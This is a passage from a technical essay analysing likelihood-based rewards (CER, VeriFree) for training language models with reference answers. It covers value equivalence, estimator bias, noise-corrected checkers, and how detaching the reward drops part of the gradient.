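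$$\rho(a,a^*)=\mathbb{E}\big[P(s')\mid a\big]=\sum_{s'}\pi(s'\mid q,a)\,P(s')$$

Here $\pi(s'\mid q,a)$ is the probability that the trace was $s'$, given that the policy ended with the answer $a$. CER is therefore the average VeriFree reward of the traces that could have led to this answer. An answer scores well if the traces likely to have led to it are also likely to lead to the reference answer.

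Applying the law of total expectation a second time shows that the expected value is still $p$. Xiao and colleagues write the argument out as sums. For one question, it runs as follows:

$$\mathbb{E}[\rho(a,a^*)]=\sum_a\pi(a\mid q)\,\rho(a,a^*)$$

$$=\sum_a\pi(a\mid q)\sum_{s'}\pi(s'\mid q,a)\,P(s')$$

$$=\sum_{s'}P(s')\sum_a\pi(a\mid q)\,\pi(s'\mid q,a)$$

$$=\sum_{s'}P(s')\,\pi(s'\mid q)=p$$

The first line averages over answers only, because the score does not depend on which trace the attempt contained. The second inserts the definition of $\rho$. The third swaps the order of the sums and moves $P(s')$ outside the sum over answers. Each term in that inner sum is the probability of ending with $a$ times the probability that $s'$ was the trace that led to it, which is the joint probability of $s'$ and $a$. Summing over all answers gives the probability of $s'$ alone, so the last line is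 the average of $P(s')$ over traces. The same argument holds when averaging over a dataset of questions.

We can see why the expected value is the same by resampling. Suppose we draw an attempt, keep its answer $a$, and discard its trace. We then draw a trace $s'$ from those that could have produced $a$, and the policy writes a new answer after $s'$. The CER of $a$ is the probability that this new answer is the reference $a^*$. Over repeated draws, $a$ and the new answer are both ordinary samples from the policy after the same trace, so they are equally likely to be $a^*$. The new answer is therefore correct with probability $p$, so the expected CER is also $p$.

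### An example with two traces

Suppose the policy writes one of two traces, $s_1$ or $s_2$, with equal probability. After $s_1$ it gives the reference answer with probability 0.9, and after $s_2$ with probability 0.2. Otherwise it gives the wrong answer $b$. The success probability is $p$ = (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55.

To find the CER of $a^*$, look at where right answers come from. The policy writes $s_1$ and then $a^*$ with probability 0.45, and $s_2$ and then $a^*$ with probability 0.10. Of all right answers, 0.45/0.55 or about 82% follow $s_1$, and the other 18% follow $s_2$. Wrong answers mostly follow $s_2$: the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.40, so only 11% follow $s_1$. The two scores are

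$$\rho(a^*,a^*)=\frac{0.45\times0.9+0.10\times0.2}{0.55}\approx0.773$$

$$\rho(b,a^*)=\frac{0.05\times0.9+0.40\times0.2}{0.45}\approx0.278$$

The three rewards differ on every kind of attempt but have the same average:

| Attempt | Probability | Exact match | VeriFree | CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$, then $a^*$ | 0.45 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.773 |
| $s_1$, then $b$ | 0.05 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.278 |
| $s_2$, then $a^*$ | 0.10 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.773 |
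| $s_2$, then $b$ | 0.40 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.278 |
| Average | | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

A right answer after the poor trace $s_2$ is mostly luck, and VeriFree gives it a reward of only 0.2. CER gives it 0.773, the same reward as any other right answer.

Both methods have to recompute their rewards as the model changes, because frozen scores would stop matching the success probability, as any fixed partial-credit score would.

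### What the CER scores can and cannot be

CER is an average of probabilities, so it lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 only if the policy would never write the reference answer after any trace that could have led to $a$, and 1 only if the policy would always write it. A wrong answer cannot get a reward of 1, because the policy wrote it after a trace where the reference answer must therefore have had a probability below 1. Xiao and colleagues state the bounds as strict, although their own conditions for the extremes allow 0 and 1. The strict bounds are correct for a real language model, because it gives every string some probability.

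Xiao and colleagues also prove that the reference answer always scores at least $p$. By Bayes' rule, which also produced the two scores in the example, the weight of each trace behind a right answer is proportional to $P(s)$. The quantity being averaged is $P(s)$ as well, so

$$\rho(a^*,a^*)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[P(s)^2]}{\mathbb{E}[P(s)]}\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[P(s)]=p$$

The inequality holds because the average of a square is never below the square of the average. The two sides are equal only if $P(s)$ is the same for every trace. Otherwise, the reference answer's score exceeds $p$ by the variance of $P(s)$ divided by $p$. In the example, the excess is 0.1225/0.55, or about 0.223.

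Since the overall average is $p$ and the reference answer scores at least $p$, wrong answers score at most $p$ on average, but an individual wrong answer can score higher. In the example, if the wrong answer after $s_1$ were $b$ and the wrong answer after $s_2$ were a different string, $c$, then $b$ would follow only the good trace. Its CER would be 0.9, while $c$ would get 0.2 and the reference answer would still get 0.773. The average would still be 0.55, but the wrong answer $b$ would have the highest score.

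If the scores were fixed, the best policy would be to answer $b$ every time. Recomputing them removes that incentive in the end, because a policy that always answers $b$ never writes $a^*$ and earns 0. But the model learns from the current scores, and in a group with all three answers, $b$ gets the largest advantage. The theorem on the reference answer's score doesn't rule this out.

### Estimating CER from a group of attempts

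The definition of CER sums over every possible trace, which is out of the question for a language model. It also uses $\pi(s'\mid q,a)$, the probability of a trace given the answer that came after it, while the model only supplies probabilities in the order in which it writes. Bayes' rule solves the second problem:

$$\rho(a,a^*)=\frac{\sum_{s'}\pi(s'\mid q)\,\pi(a\mid s',q)\,P(s')}{\sum_{s'}\pi(s'\mid q)\,\pi(a\mid s',q)}$$

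Both sums are now averages over traces that the policy writes in the ordinary way, so a sample of $M$ traces can stand in for all of them:

$$\hat\rho(a)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\pi(a\mid s_j,q)\,P(s_j)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\pi(a\mid s_j,q)}$$

This is a weighted average of the VeriFree rewards of the sampled traces. A trace gets a large weight if the policy would be likely to write $a$ after it.

Training already produces $N$ attempts per question, and Xiao and colleagues reuse those traces by setting $M=N$. This requires no extra sampling, but it does require extra passes through the model to compute the probability of each distinct answer after each trace. With 16 attempts, the model computes up to 256 probabilities for its own answers and another 16 for the reference answer. Identical answers have identical scores, so if only ten of the 16 answers are distinct, the total falls to 176, including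 the reference answer.

This estimate still has the expected value $p$, because reusing the traces completely removes the bias that a ratio of two sample averages usually has as an estimate of the ratio of the true averages. Whiteley notes in *Lecture 3*, a set of slides on importance sampling, that weighted averages of this form are biased, although the bias vanishes as the sample grows. Xiao and colleagues prove value equivalence for the exact CER but do not examine the estimate, so the following derivation is an addition to their paper.

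Fix the $N$ traces. Attempt $i$ ends with answer $a$ with probability $\pi(a\mid s_i,q)$, so the expected average score of the group is

$$\frac1N\sum_a\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi(a\mid s_i,q)\Big]\hat\rho(a)$$

The bracket is exactly the denominator of $\hat\rho(a)$. The two cancel and leave

$$\frac1N\sum_a\sum_{j=1}^{N}\pi(a\mid s_j,q)\,P(s_j)=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}P(s_j)$$

where the last step uses the fact that the probabilities of all answers after a given trace add up to 1. The group's expected average is therefore the average of its VeriFree rewards, whatever the traces are. Averaging over traces then gives $p$ exactly, for a group of any size. In a group of one, the estimate is simply $P(s_1)$, the VeriFree reward.

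The cancellation happens separately for each answer, before the sum over $a$, so a stronger result holds. Among attempts that end with a particular answer $a$, the estimated score averages exactly $\rho(a,a^*)$. In the two-trace example with groups of two, a right answer may score 0.9, 0.773 or 0.2, depending on which traces are in the group, but its average score is 0.773.

If the estimate uses $M$ separate traces instead, the denominator comes from those traces and no longer cancels against the probabilities of the answers. In the two-trace example, three separate traces give an expected score of about 0.548 instead of 0.55. This bias is negligible, but it can be large when good traces are rare. Suppose a good trace appears 10% of the time and leads to the right answer with probability 0.99, while all other traces do so with probability 0.01, and there is only one wrong answer. The success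 probability is then 0.108. With two separate traces, the expected score is only 0.040, because in 81% of cases neither trace is good and a right answer scores only 0.01. With reused traces, each answer's own trace is always in the sample, and the expected score is 0.108.

A drawback of reuse is that every trace in the group now affects every score, so the rewards of the other fifteen attempts are no longer independent of attempt $i$. The proof that a leave-one-out baseline leaves the expected update unchanged relied on that independence.

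### Adding a term whose average is zero

Another construction starts from a partial-credit score and removes its effect on the average. Let $h(s,a)$ be any bonus, and give each attempt the reward

$$R+h(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_\pi[h]$$

The bonus minus its average has mean zero, so the expected reward is $p$. The average has to come from the current policy, so the subtracted term changes as the policy changes. This avoids the impossibility result, because a fixed term with mean zero under every policy would have to be zero for every output.

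In the question about multiples of 7, suppose the answer 13 earns a bonus of 0.6 and all other answers earn none. A policy that answers 14 half the time, and 13 and 94 a quarter of the time each, has an average bonus of 0.15. Subtracting that average leaves rewards of 0.85 for 14, 0.45 for 13 and −0.15 for 94, which average to 0.5, the success probability. If training changes the probabilities to 60% for 14 and 20% each for 13 and 94, the average bonus falls to 0.12. The rewards become 0.88, 0.48 and −0.12, and their average rises to 0.6.

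Subtracting the average bonus restores the expected value for any score, even a foolish one such as a bonus for answering 94. It also changes nothing about training with RLOO if the program treats the average bonus as a constant, because subtracting the same 0.15 from every reward in a group cancels out of the advantages. The model gets the same updates as it would from the fixed scores 1, 0.6 and 0, and those updates can make the right answer less likely. An equal expected value is therefore not evidence that a graded reward trains the model well.

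Every value-equivalent reward has this form, because its difference from exact match must average to zero. In the two-trace example, CER lowers the reward for each right answer by 0.227 and raises it for each wrong one by 0.278. Right answers make up 55% of attempts and wrong ones 45%, so each change shifts the average by about 0.125, and the two cancel. VeriFree's difference from exact match averages to zero after each trace separately, which is a stricter condition.

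Pan, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *ABC*, use zero-mean terms to make updates less noisy, not to grade answers. A second model, called a critic, estimates for each token how much better or worse that choice was than the policy's average choice at the same point. The method centres these estimates so that their average, weighted by the policy's next-token probabilities, is always zero. Subtracting their sum from the reward therefore leaves the expected reward unchanged, even if the critic's estimates are poor. The subtraction can still change the expected update, so Pan and colleagues add a separate correction to keep that update right.

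A reward computed from the current policy does not necessarily preserve the expected value. Potential-based shaping, for example, adds $-\Phi(x_0)$ to the total reward, which does not change which policy is best if the potential of the question, $\Phi(x_0)$, is fixed. But if the potential is the current policy's chance of success given the text so far, then $\Phi(x_0)$ is the policy's chance of success on the question, $p$, and the expected total reward is $p-p=0$ for every policy. *Length Value Model* (2026), which considers shaping with a model that predicts output length, recommends a pretrained and fixed potential because the usual guarantee does not directly cover one that changes with the policy.

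### Correcting a checker that makes random mistakes

So far we have assumed that the checker is a perfect string comparison. A real checker sometimes accepts a wrong answer (a false positive) or rejects a right one (a false negative). If we know how often each happens, we can choose scores for "accepted" and "rejected" so that the average score for any answer is the same as a perfect checker would give.

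Write $e_+$ for the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer, $e_-$ for the chance that it rejects a right one, $u$ for the score of an accepted answer and $v$ for the score of a rejected one. Right answers should average 1 and wrong answers 0:

$$(1-e_-)\,u+e_-\,v=1$$

$$e_+\,u+(1-e_+)\,v=0$$

The solution is

$$u=\frac{1-e_+}{1-e_+-e_-},\qquad v=\frac{-e_+}{1-e_+-e_-}$$

If the checker has a 10% false positive rate and a 20% false negative rate, the corrected reward is 0.9/0.7 ≈ 1.286 for an accepted answer and −0.1/0.7 ≈ −0.143 for a rejected one. A right answer is accepted 80% of the time, so its reward averages 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1. A wrong answer is accepted 10% of the time, so its reward averages 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0. If the policy is right 55% of the time, the checker accepts 48.5% of its answers, but the corrected rewards average 0.55.

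This is consistent with the impossibility result because each answer's reward, averaged over the checker's mistakes, is exactly its exact-match score, as the proof requires. The grading comes from the randomness of the verdict, so it doesn't indicate which wrong answers are better than others.

The scores also have to leave the range from 0 to 1. If the checker sometimes rejects right answers, those answers can average 1 only if one of the two scores exceeds 1 or both equal 1. If both equal 1, wrong answers average 1 as well. The worse the checker, the more extreme the scores become. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) measured a reward model for code that accepted 53% of wrong programs and rejected 23.3% of right ones. For this model, the formula gives about 1.98 for acceptance and −2.24 for rejection.

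El Mansouri and colleagues adapted the correction from work by Natarajan and colleagues (2013) on training classifiers with mislabelled examples. To estimate the error rates for grade-school mathematics, they set aside 20% of the training questions, changed the numbers in half of the correct answers to make them wrong, and counted the checker's mistakes. The correction depends on accurate estimates. If the checker rejects 30% of right answers but the formula assumes 20%, right answers receive an average reward of 0.86 instead of 1.

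In a separate test, they flipped the true rewards at random with known probabilities. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, the correction improved the final accuracy of all five models by between 0.7 and 11.2 percentage points. The largest gain took a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 71.0%, compared with 65.7% when it was trained on the true rewards. This is suspicious, because corrected rewards cannot contain more information than the true ones.

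These results may have another explanation. The runs used Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that subtracts the group average without dividing by the standard deviation. Since every question had the same error rates, the correction simply divided all advantages by 0.7, making them about 1.43 times as large relative to the objective's penalty for moving away from the original model. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularisation, but it weakens this penalty's relative influence. A run with uncorrected rewards and a smaller penalty would be a useful comparison.

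Even without the correction, policies rank the same on a single question as they do under exact match, as long as the two error rates add up to less than 1. The average uncorrected reward is 0.1 for a wrong answer and 0.8 for a right one, which is a positive linear rescaling of exact match. The correction matters more when error rates differ between questions, because applying the formula with the right rates for each question restores their equal weight in the objective.

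Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, call this type of repair a backward correction and also propose a forward correction. The forward correction reweights the terms of the update so that its expected direction is right, and it needs only the false-negative rate. They estimate that rate during training by having a small language model recheck answers that a rule-based checker rejected. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies on checker errors, report that rechecking about 10% of the rejected answers is enough to estimate the rate. They also note that the backward correction becomes noisy as the error rates grow.

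Both corrections assume that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is right, which isn't true of many checkers. A rule-based checker always gives the same string the same verdict, so its corrected reward is a fixed score and the impossibility result applies. Suppose a checker always accepts "2" and always rejects "x = 2", and the policy writes "x = 2" in 20% of its right answers and "2" in the rest. The measured false-negative rate is 20%, and with 10% false positives, the corrected reward for right answers averages 1, as intended. If the policy later writes only "2", that average rises to 1.286, and if it writes only "x = 2", the average falls to −0.143.

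Such fixed mistakes are common. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. They also describe an experiment that used the model's own typical errors as reference answers. The forward correction failed there even with the true error rates. No study in their survey had tested either correction against false positives that a model can learn to trigger.

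## Why the same expected value does not give the same gradient

If two rewards have the same expected value under every policy, those expected values also have the same gradient. For exact match, VeriFree and CER, that gradient is $\nabla_\theta\,p$. But REINFORCE gives that gradient only if the reward does not depend on the model's parameters, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of training with random rewards, also notes. The VeriFree and CER rewards do depend on the parameters, so REINFORCE misses the expected gradient of the reward itself. VeriFree adds this term, but CER leaves it out.

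### The two parts of the gradient

Write $R_\theta(y)$ for a reward that may change with the parameters. The expected reward is a sum of products, so the product rule applies:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R_\theta]=\sum_y R_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\,\pi(y\mid q)+\sum_y \pi(y\mid q)\,\nabla_\theta R_\theta(y)$$

$$=\mathbb{E}_y\big[R_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid q)\big]+\mathbb{E}_y\big[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(y)\big]$$

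One part of the gradient comes from changing what the model writes, and the other from changing the reward each output gets. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) calls these the score-function part and the path-wise part. REINFORCE computes only the score-function part.

Rewards with the same expected value $p$ can split $\nabla_\theta\,p$ very differently between the part that comes from changes in the probability of each attempt and the part that comes from changes in the reward for each attempt. With exact match, all of the gradient is in the first part, because the result of a string comparison doesn't depend on $\theta$. With a reward of $p$ for every attempt, the first part is zero and all of the gradient is in the second.

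Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, derive the same formula and show how to implement it. Training software finds derivatives automatically, but a programmer can detach a quantity, which means that the software treats it as a constant. For a reward that depends on the trace, their training objective for each sampled trace is

$$\big[R_\theta(s)-c\big]_{\text{detached}}\,\log\pi(s\mid q)+R_\theta(s)$$

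where $c$ is a baseline. Differentiating the first term gives the first part of the gradient. The reward in the second term is not detached, so differentiating it gives the second part.

### VeriFree keeps both parts

VeriFree's reward is $P(s)$, the chance of writing the reference answer after trace $s$. Since $\nabla_\theta P(s)=P(s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a^*\mid s,q)$, the two parts are

$$\nabla_\theta\,p=\mathbb{E}_s\big[P(s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(s\mid q)\big]+\mathbb{E}_s\big[P(s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a^*\mid s,q)\big]$$

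Zhou and colleagues call these the reasoning term and the reference answer term. The reasoning term favours traces that often lead to the right answer. The reference answer term is supervised learning on $a^*$, weighted more heavily after good traces than after poor ones.

Exact match has the same expected update as VeriFree. It multiplies $\nabla_\theta\log\pi(s\mid q)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a\mid s,q)$ by 1 if $a$ is the reference answer $a^*$ and by 0 otherwise. After a given trace $s$, the policy writes $a^*$ with probability $P(s)$, so averaging over its answers gives $P(s)\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi(s\mid q)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a^*\mid s,q)\right]$, which contains both of VeriFree's terms.

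The two-trace example, in which $s_1$ leads to the right answer 90% of the time and $s_2$ 20% of the time, shows the effect of each part. The policy makes three choices: which trace to write, how to answer after $s_1$, and how to answer after $s_2$. The expected updates below assume that one parameter controls the log-odds of each choice. The CER column uses a result derived later.

| Log-odds of | Exact match | VeriFree | VeriFree, first part only | CER |
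|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ over $s_2$ | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.087 |
| $a^*$ over $b$ after $s_1$ | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0 | 0.022 |
| $a^*$ over $b$ after $s_2$ | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0 | 0.040 |

With only its first part, VeriFree would train the model to choose $s_1$ more often but not to answer better after it, so $p$ could never exceed 0.9.

The second part also needs different treatment when training subtracts a baseline. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that VeriFree weights the reasoning term by the leave-one-out advantage but the reference answer term by the reward itself. The policy samples the trace, so a baseline's effect on the reasoning term averages to zero. But the program inserts the reference answer instead of sampling it, so this argument doesn't apply to the answer term. In the two-trace example, subtracting 0.55 from both answer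 weights would change the update for $s_2$ from +0.080 to −0.140, and training would make the right answer less likely after $s_2$.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared the two methods on two mathematics datasets, with 32 attempts per question and two runs per setting. With sampled answers, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model had the same success rate under both methods, about 41.4% on one dataset and 28.5% on the other. A Qwen model of the same size did about two percentage points better with exact match on both datasets. These results are roughly what we would expect if the two methods had equal expected updates, although the exact-match runs also gave a tenth of the full reward for a wrong answer in the right format.

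### CER drops the second part

Xiao and colleagues detach the reward, so CER's update is only the first part. It takes a simple form because the score depends on the answer alone. Summing over all the traces that could precede each answer gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\rho(a,a^*)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(s,a\mid q)\big]=\sum_a\rho(a,a^*)\,\nabla_\theta\,\pi(a\mid q)$$

Each answer's overall probability gets a push in proportion to its CER. The missing part is

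$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid q)\,\nabla_\theta\,\rho(a,a^*)$$

and the two add up to $\nabla_\theta\,p$. Xiao and colleagues write that the gradient of their objective is approximately equal to the detached update. But the missing part is not a sampling error, and more attempts per question would not make the approximation any better.

They say they detach to keep learning stable, and cite earlier work on training from human preferences. In that work, however, detaching did no harm. The reward was a separate model's score minus a penalty proportional to $\log(\pi(y\mid q)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid q))$ for drifting from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Only $\log\pi(y\mid q)$ depends on $\theta$, and its gradient averages to zero over the policy's own samples, so the second part is zero.

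*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) studies a reward for training without reference answers, for which detaching is also harmless. The reward for an answer is the probability that an independent second sample would agree with it, so the expected reward is $\sum_a\pi(a\mid q)^2$. Both parts of the gradient equal $\sum_a\pi(a\mid q)\,\nabla_\theta\,\pi(a\mid q)$, so detaching only halves the step. For CER, the second part is generally nonzero and different from the first.

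Some methods deliberately leave out part of a gradient. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains a model's behaviour and its explanations of that behaviour to agree, and has versions that update only one of the two. *Efficient Paths and Dense Rewards* (2026) rewards each reasoning step for raising the log-probability of the reference answer above its value at the previous step. It detaches the previous value so that the model cannot increase its reward by first lowering that value. CER does not need to detach anything, because its full gradient is $\nabla_\theta\,p$ and the model can increase $p$ only by writing the reference answer more often.

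Restoring the second part would make CER's expected update identical to exact match's. Any average difference between what a model learns from CER and from exact match must therefore come from detaching the reward.

A related mistake is well documented for the drift penalty. Its average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Some programs estimate this divergence from samples and then differentiate the estimate. This keeps the second part and drops the first, which is the reverse of CER's omission. Tang and Munos examine three such estimates:

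- The simplest is the log-ratio itself. Its average is right, but its derivative averages to zero, so the penalty does nothing.
- A less noisy estimate also has the right average. Its derivative belongs to the divergence with the two distributions swapped, so training settles on a different policy.
- A squared version of the log-ratio has the wrong average, but its expected derivative is right.

The right value is neither necessary nor sufficient for the right gradient, and a wrong gradient can considerably change the final policy. Suppose that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives two outputs equal probability, that they earn 1 and 0, and that the penalty has a weight of 0.25. By Tang and Munos's formulas, the intended optimal policy produces the better output 98.2% of the time, while the policy trained with the second estimate produces it 89.0% of the time. Later work treats value and gradient separately.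 *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gives each its own column in a table of estimates, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) checks whether estimates with the right average also produce the right gradient.

### When CER's update is right, weak or zero

Xiao and colleagues do not analyse how the detached update differs from $\nabla_\theta\,p$, so the derivations below are additions to their paper. These derivations use exact CER scores and average over all possible attempts, so they leave out the effects of noise.

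**The trace fixes the answer.** Suppose each trace allows only one answer, as when it already states the result and the model copies it. Then $P(s)$ is 1 for traces that end in $a^*$ and 0 for all others. The reference answer scores 1 and every wrong answer scores 0, so CER equals the exact-match reward and gives the same update.

**The answer does not depend on the trace.** Suppose the answer has the same distribution after every trace, as when a model has settled on "yes" or "no" before it starts to reason. Then $P(s)=p$ for every trace and every answer scores $p$, so the equal pushes cancel and the update is zero. The model learns nothing from this question, even if it is wrong 99% of the time. Exact match and VeriFree still raise the probability of the reference answer, because their gradient terms for the answer remain nonzero. *BOW* (2025), which trains models to reason before predicting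 the next word, describes the same difference for rewards that depend only on the answer, where the gradient for the reasoning vanishes if the answer does not depend on the trace, but the gradient for the answer may not.

**There are only two answers.** Let the policy write either $a^*$ or one wrong answer $b$. Their probabilities add up to 1, so $\nabla_\theta\,\pi(b\mid q)=-\nabla_\theta\,p$, and CER's update is

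$$\big[\rho(a^*,a^*)-\rho(b,a^*)\big]\,\nabla_\theta\,p$$

The reference answer's score is $\mathbb{E}[P^2]/p$. The same use of Bayes' rule gives $b$ a score of $(p-\mathbb{E}[P^2])/(1-p)$. Subtracting,

$$\rho(a^*,a^*)-\rho(b,a^*)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[P^2]-p^2}{p(1-p)}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(P)}{p(1-p)}$$

CER's update therefore points in the same direction as the exact-match update but is shorter, with its length multiplied by this factor. In the two-trace example, the factor is 0.1225/0.2475, or about 0.495, which is also the difference between the two scores (0.773 − 0.278).

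The denominator $p(1-p)$ is the variance of the exact-match reward, and $\mathrm{Var}(P)$ is the part of that variance due to differences between traces. The factor is close to 1 if the trace almost determines whether the answer is right, and close to 0 if success depends mostly on chance after the trace is written. If half the traces succeed 31% of the time and the other half 29%, the factor is about 0.0005, and the update is about 2,000 times smaller than with exact match.

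The factor also changes during training. As the model in the two-trace example learns to prefer $s_1$, the traces it writes become more alike. If it always wrote $s_1$, both answers would score 0.9 and learning would stop, with 10% of the answers still wrong. CER can train a model to write better traces, but once all its traces are equally good, CER no longer improves the answers that follow them.

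CER shortens the step by a different factor for each question, so it also changes how much each question counts, which a higher learning rate cannot correct. Suppose that increasing one parameter raises the success probability on question A at a rate of 1 and lowers it on question B at a rate of 2. The exact-match gradient is 1 − 2 = −1, so training decreases the parameter and total success rises. If CER's factors are 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, its gradient is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so training increases the parameter and total success falls, even though each question's update alone would raise success on that question.

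### An update that lowers the success probability

With three or more answers, CER's update can point the wrong way even on a single question. For example, in the earlier question about multiples of 7, trace $s_1$ uses the right method but usually ends in a miscount, so it leads to the correct answer, 14, less often than to 13. Trace $s_2$ uses a wrong method and always leads to 94. The policy is a softmax with one parameter for each of the three trace-answer pairs. The starting probabilities are 0.1 for $(s_1, 14)$, 0.6 for $(s_1, 13)$ and 0.3 for $(s_2, 94)$.

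After $s_1$, the chance of writing 14 is 0.1/0.7 = 1/7, and after $s_2$ it is 0. Both 14 and 13 only ever follow $s_1$, so both have a CER of 1/7, while 94 has a CER of 0. The average score is 0.7 × 1/7 = 0.1, which equals the success probability, as the equivalence theorem requires. The gradient for each parameter splits like this:

| Trace and answer | Probability | CER | Part CER keeps | Part CER drops | Full gradient |
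|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$, 14 (correct) | 0.1 | 1/7 | +0.0043 | +0.0857 | +0.09 |
| $s_1$, 13 | 0.6 | 1/7 | +0.0257 | −0.0857 | −0.06 |
| $s_2$, 94 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.03 | 0 | −0.03 |

The last column is also the exact-match gradient. CER drops the only part of the gradient that favours 14 over 13. In the part it keeps, the two answers have the same advantage, but 13 is six times as common, so its parameter rises six times as fast.

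For a very small step under CER, the success probability falls at a rate of about 0.00026 per unit of step size. With exact match, it rises at a rate of 0.0126. The answer 13 gains the most probability under CER, at a rate of 0.0113, and almost all of it comes from the answer 94.

Further training does not correct this. As 94 becomes rarer, 13 keeps gaining on 14 and $p$ keeps falling, to about 0.077 when 94 is down to 10% and about 0.03 at 1%. Going from 10% to 1% takes more than twenty times as long as reaching 10%, so a run of ordinary length would seemingly end with $p$ well below 1/7. Given unlimited time, $p$ would approach 0, whereas with exact match it would rise to 1.

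The slowdown has the same cause as it does when the answer ignores the trace. Without 94, every trace is $s_1$ and both remaining answers earn the same reward, so nothing favours one over the other.

The equivalence theorem still holds. Expected CER is $p$ under every policy, so the best policy always answers 14 and has an expected score of 1. But the detached update is also zero at other policies. In this example, it is zero whenever the policy never writes 94, however it divides its answers between 14 and 13. With exact match, the update is zero only where $p$ is 0 or 1. CER therefore has the same expected value and best policy as exact match, but loses the guarantee that training moves towards that policy.

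The starting probabilities matter too. If 14 had a probability of 0.6 and 13 had 0.1, the same rule would favour 14, and $p$ would rise. Among answers with equal scores, this policy moves towards whichever is already more common. Rewards that use no reference answer have a similar effect. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) finds that rewarding a model for its own confidence makes its already likely answers more likely. For their agreement reward, Hwang and Hwang prove that, if the incentive to explore is too weak, almost every run ends with the answer that was most common at the start.

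The fall in $p$ depends on how the optimiser measures a step. Natural policy gradient, a variant of the update rule, removes the extra push for common outputs. With one parameter per output, each output's log-probability then changes in proportion to its advantage, and CER changes the success probability at the rate

$$p\,\big[\rho(a^*,a^*)-p\big]=\mathbb{E}[P^2]-p^2=\mathrm{Var}(P)$$

The rate for exact match is $p(1-p)$, so the factor from the two-answer case now applies to any number of answers. Because a variance is never negative, $p$ can no longer fall. In the example, the probabilities of 14 and 13 grow in their original ratio of 1 to 6 while 94 disappears, and $p$ rises from 0.1 to 1/7 and stays there.

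### How shared parameters change the result

A language model uses the same parameters for all its outputs, rather than a separate one for every pair of trace and answer. It writes the trace first and then the answer, so a training step that makes $s_1$ more likely pushes up the probability of 14 as well as 13.

This reply is right about the falling success probability. Suppose one parameter controls the log-odds of $s_1$ over $s_2$, and another controls the log-odds of 14 over 13 after $s_1$. CER increases the first and does not change the second, because 14 and 13 have equal scores. The success probability now rises at a rate of 0.0009 under CER, compared with 0.0082 under exact match. But under CER it still stops at 1/7, because the second parameter never changes.

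Sharing parameters cannot remove such resting points when training uses only one question. The gradient for a shared parameter is a weighted sum of the gradients for the separate log-probabilities, so if all of those are zero, the sum is zero too. Conversely, Hwang and Hwang prove that, for their rewards, a network that can adjust all its output scores independently has resting points only where a policy with one parameter per output has them. Their result assumes exact gradients and leaves out momentum, which most optimisers use.

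Training on other questions can help more, because a resting point for one question is seldom a resting point for the whole dataset. A model trained on thousands of problems may learn from some of them to count more carefully. This could make 14 more likely than 13, even though the model learns nothing about that choice from the multiples-of-7 question. But if the model tends to miscount after good reasoning on most questions, CER gives it little push to count better on any of them.

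For this question, Xiao and colleagues published scores of 0.752 for 14, 0.313 for 13 and almost 0 for 94. These scores are much less worrying than the example, because some traces must have led mainly to 14. If those were the only answers and the scores were exact, the average score could equal $p$ only if 13 was about 0.79 times as common as 14. A CER step would then raise $p$, even with one parameter per output. The dangerous case requires a wrong answer that comes after nearly the same traces as the right one and is more common. That seems most likely on hard questions with one tempting mistake near the end, though nobody appears to have measured how often it happens.

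A direct test would train the same model in three ways: with exact match, with CER as published, and with CER with its missing part restored. Exact match and restored CER have the same expected update, so any difference between them would come from noise. A difference between published and restored CER would show the effect of detaching. If published CER did better, the omission would be helping, and the equivalence theorem would not explain why.

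Another check requires less compute because it needs no training run. For each question, one could draw many attempts from a fixed model, estimate both CER's update and $\nabla_\theta\,p$, and take their dot product. A negative dot product would mean that a small CER step on that question lowers its success probability. One could start with questions where a wrong answer is more common than the right one and scores about as well. CER already computes the probabilities needed to find them.

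## Variance: less noise, and sometimes less signal

The expected update is an average over unlimited samples, but a real run estimates it from a handful of attempts. If two rewards have the same expected update, the one with less noisy estimates should train the model faster. Zhou and colleagues prove that VeriFree's estimates are less noisy than those from exact match. But a reward can also vary less because it no longer separates good attempts from bad ones, so lower variance alone doesn't make graded rewards better.

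### Exact match has the largest variance

Take any reward $r$ that lies between 0 and 1 and has average $p$. A number in this range is never smaller than its square, so $r^2\le r$, and

$$\mathrm{Var}(r)=\mathbb{E}[r^2]-p^2\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[r]-p^2=p(1-p)$$

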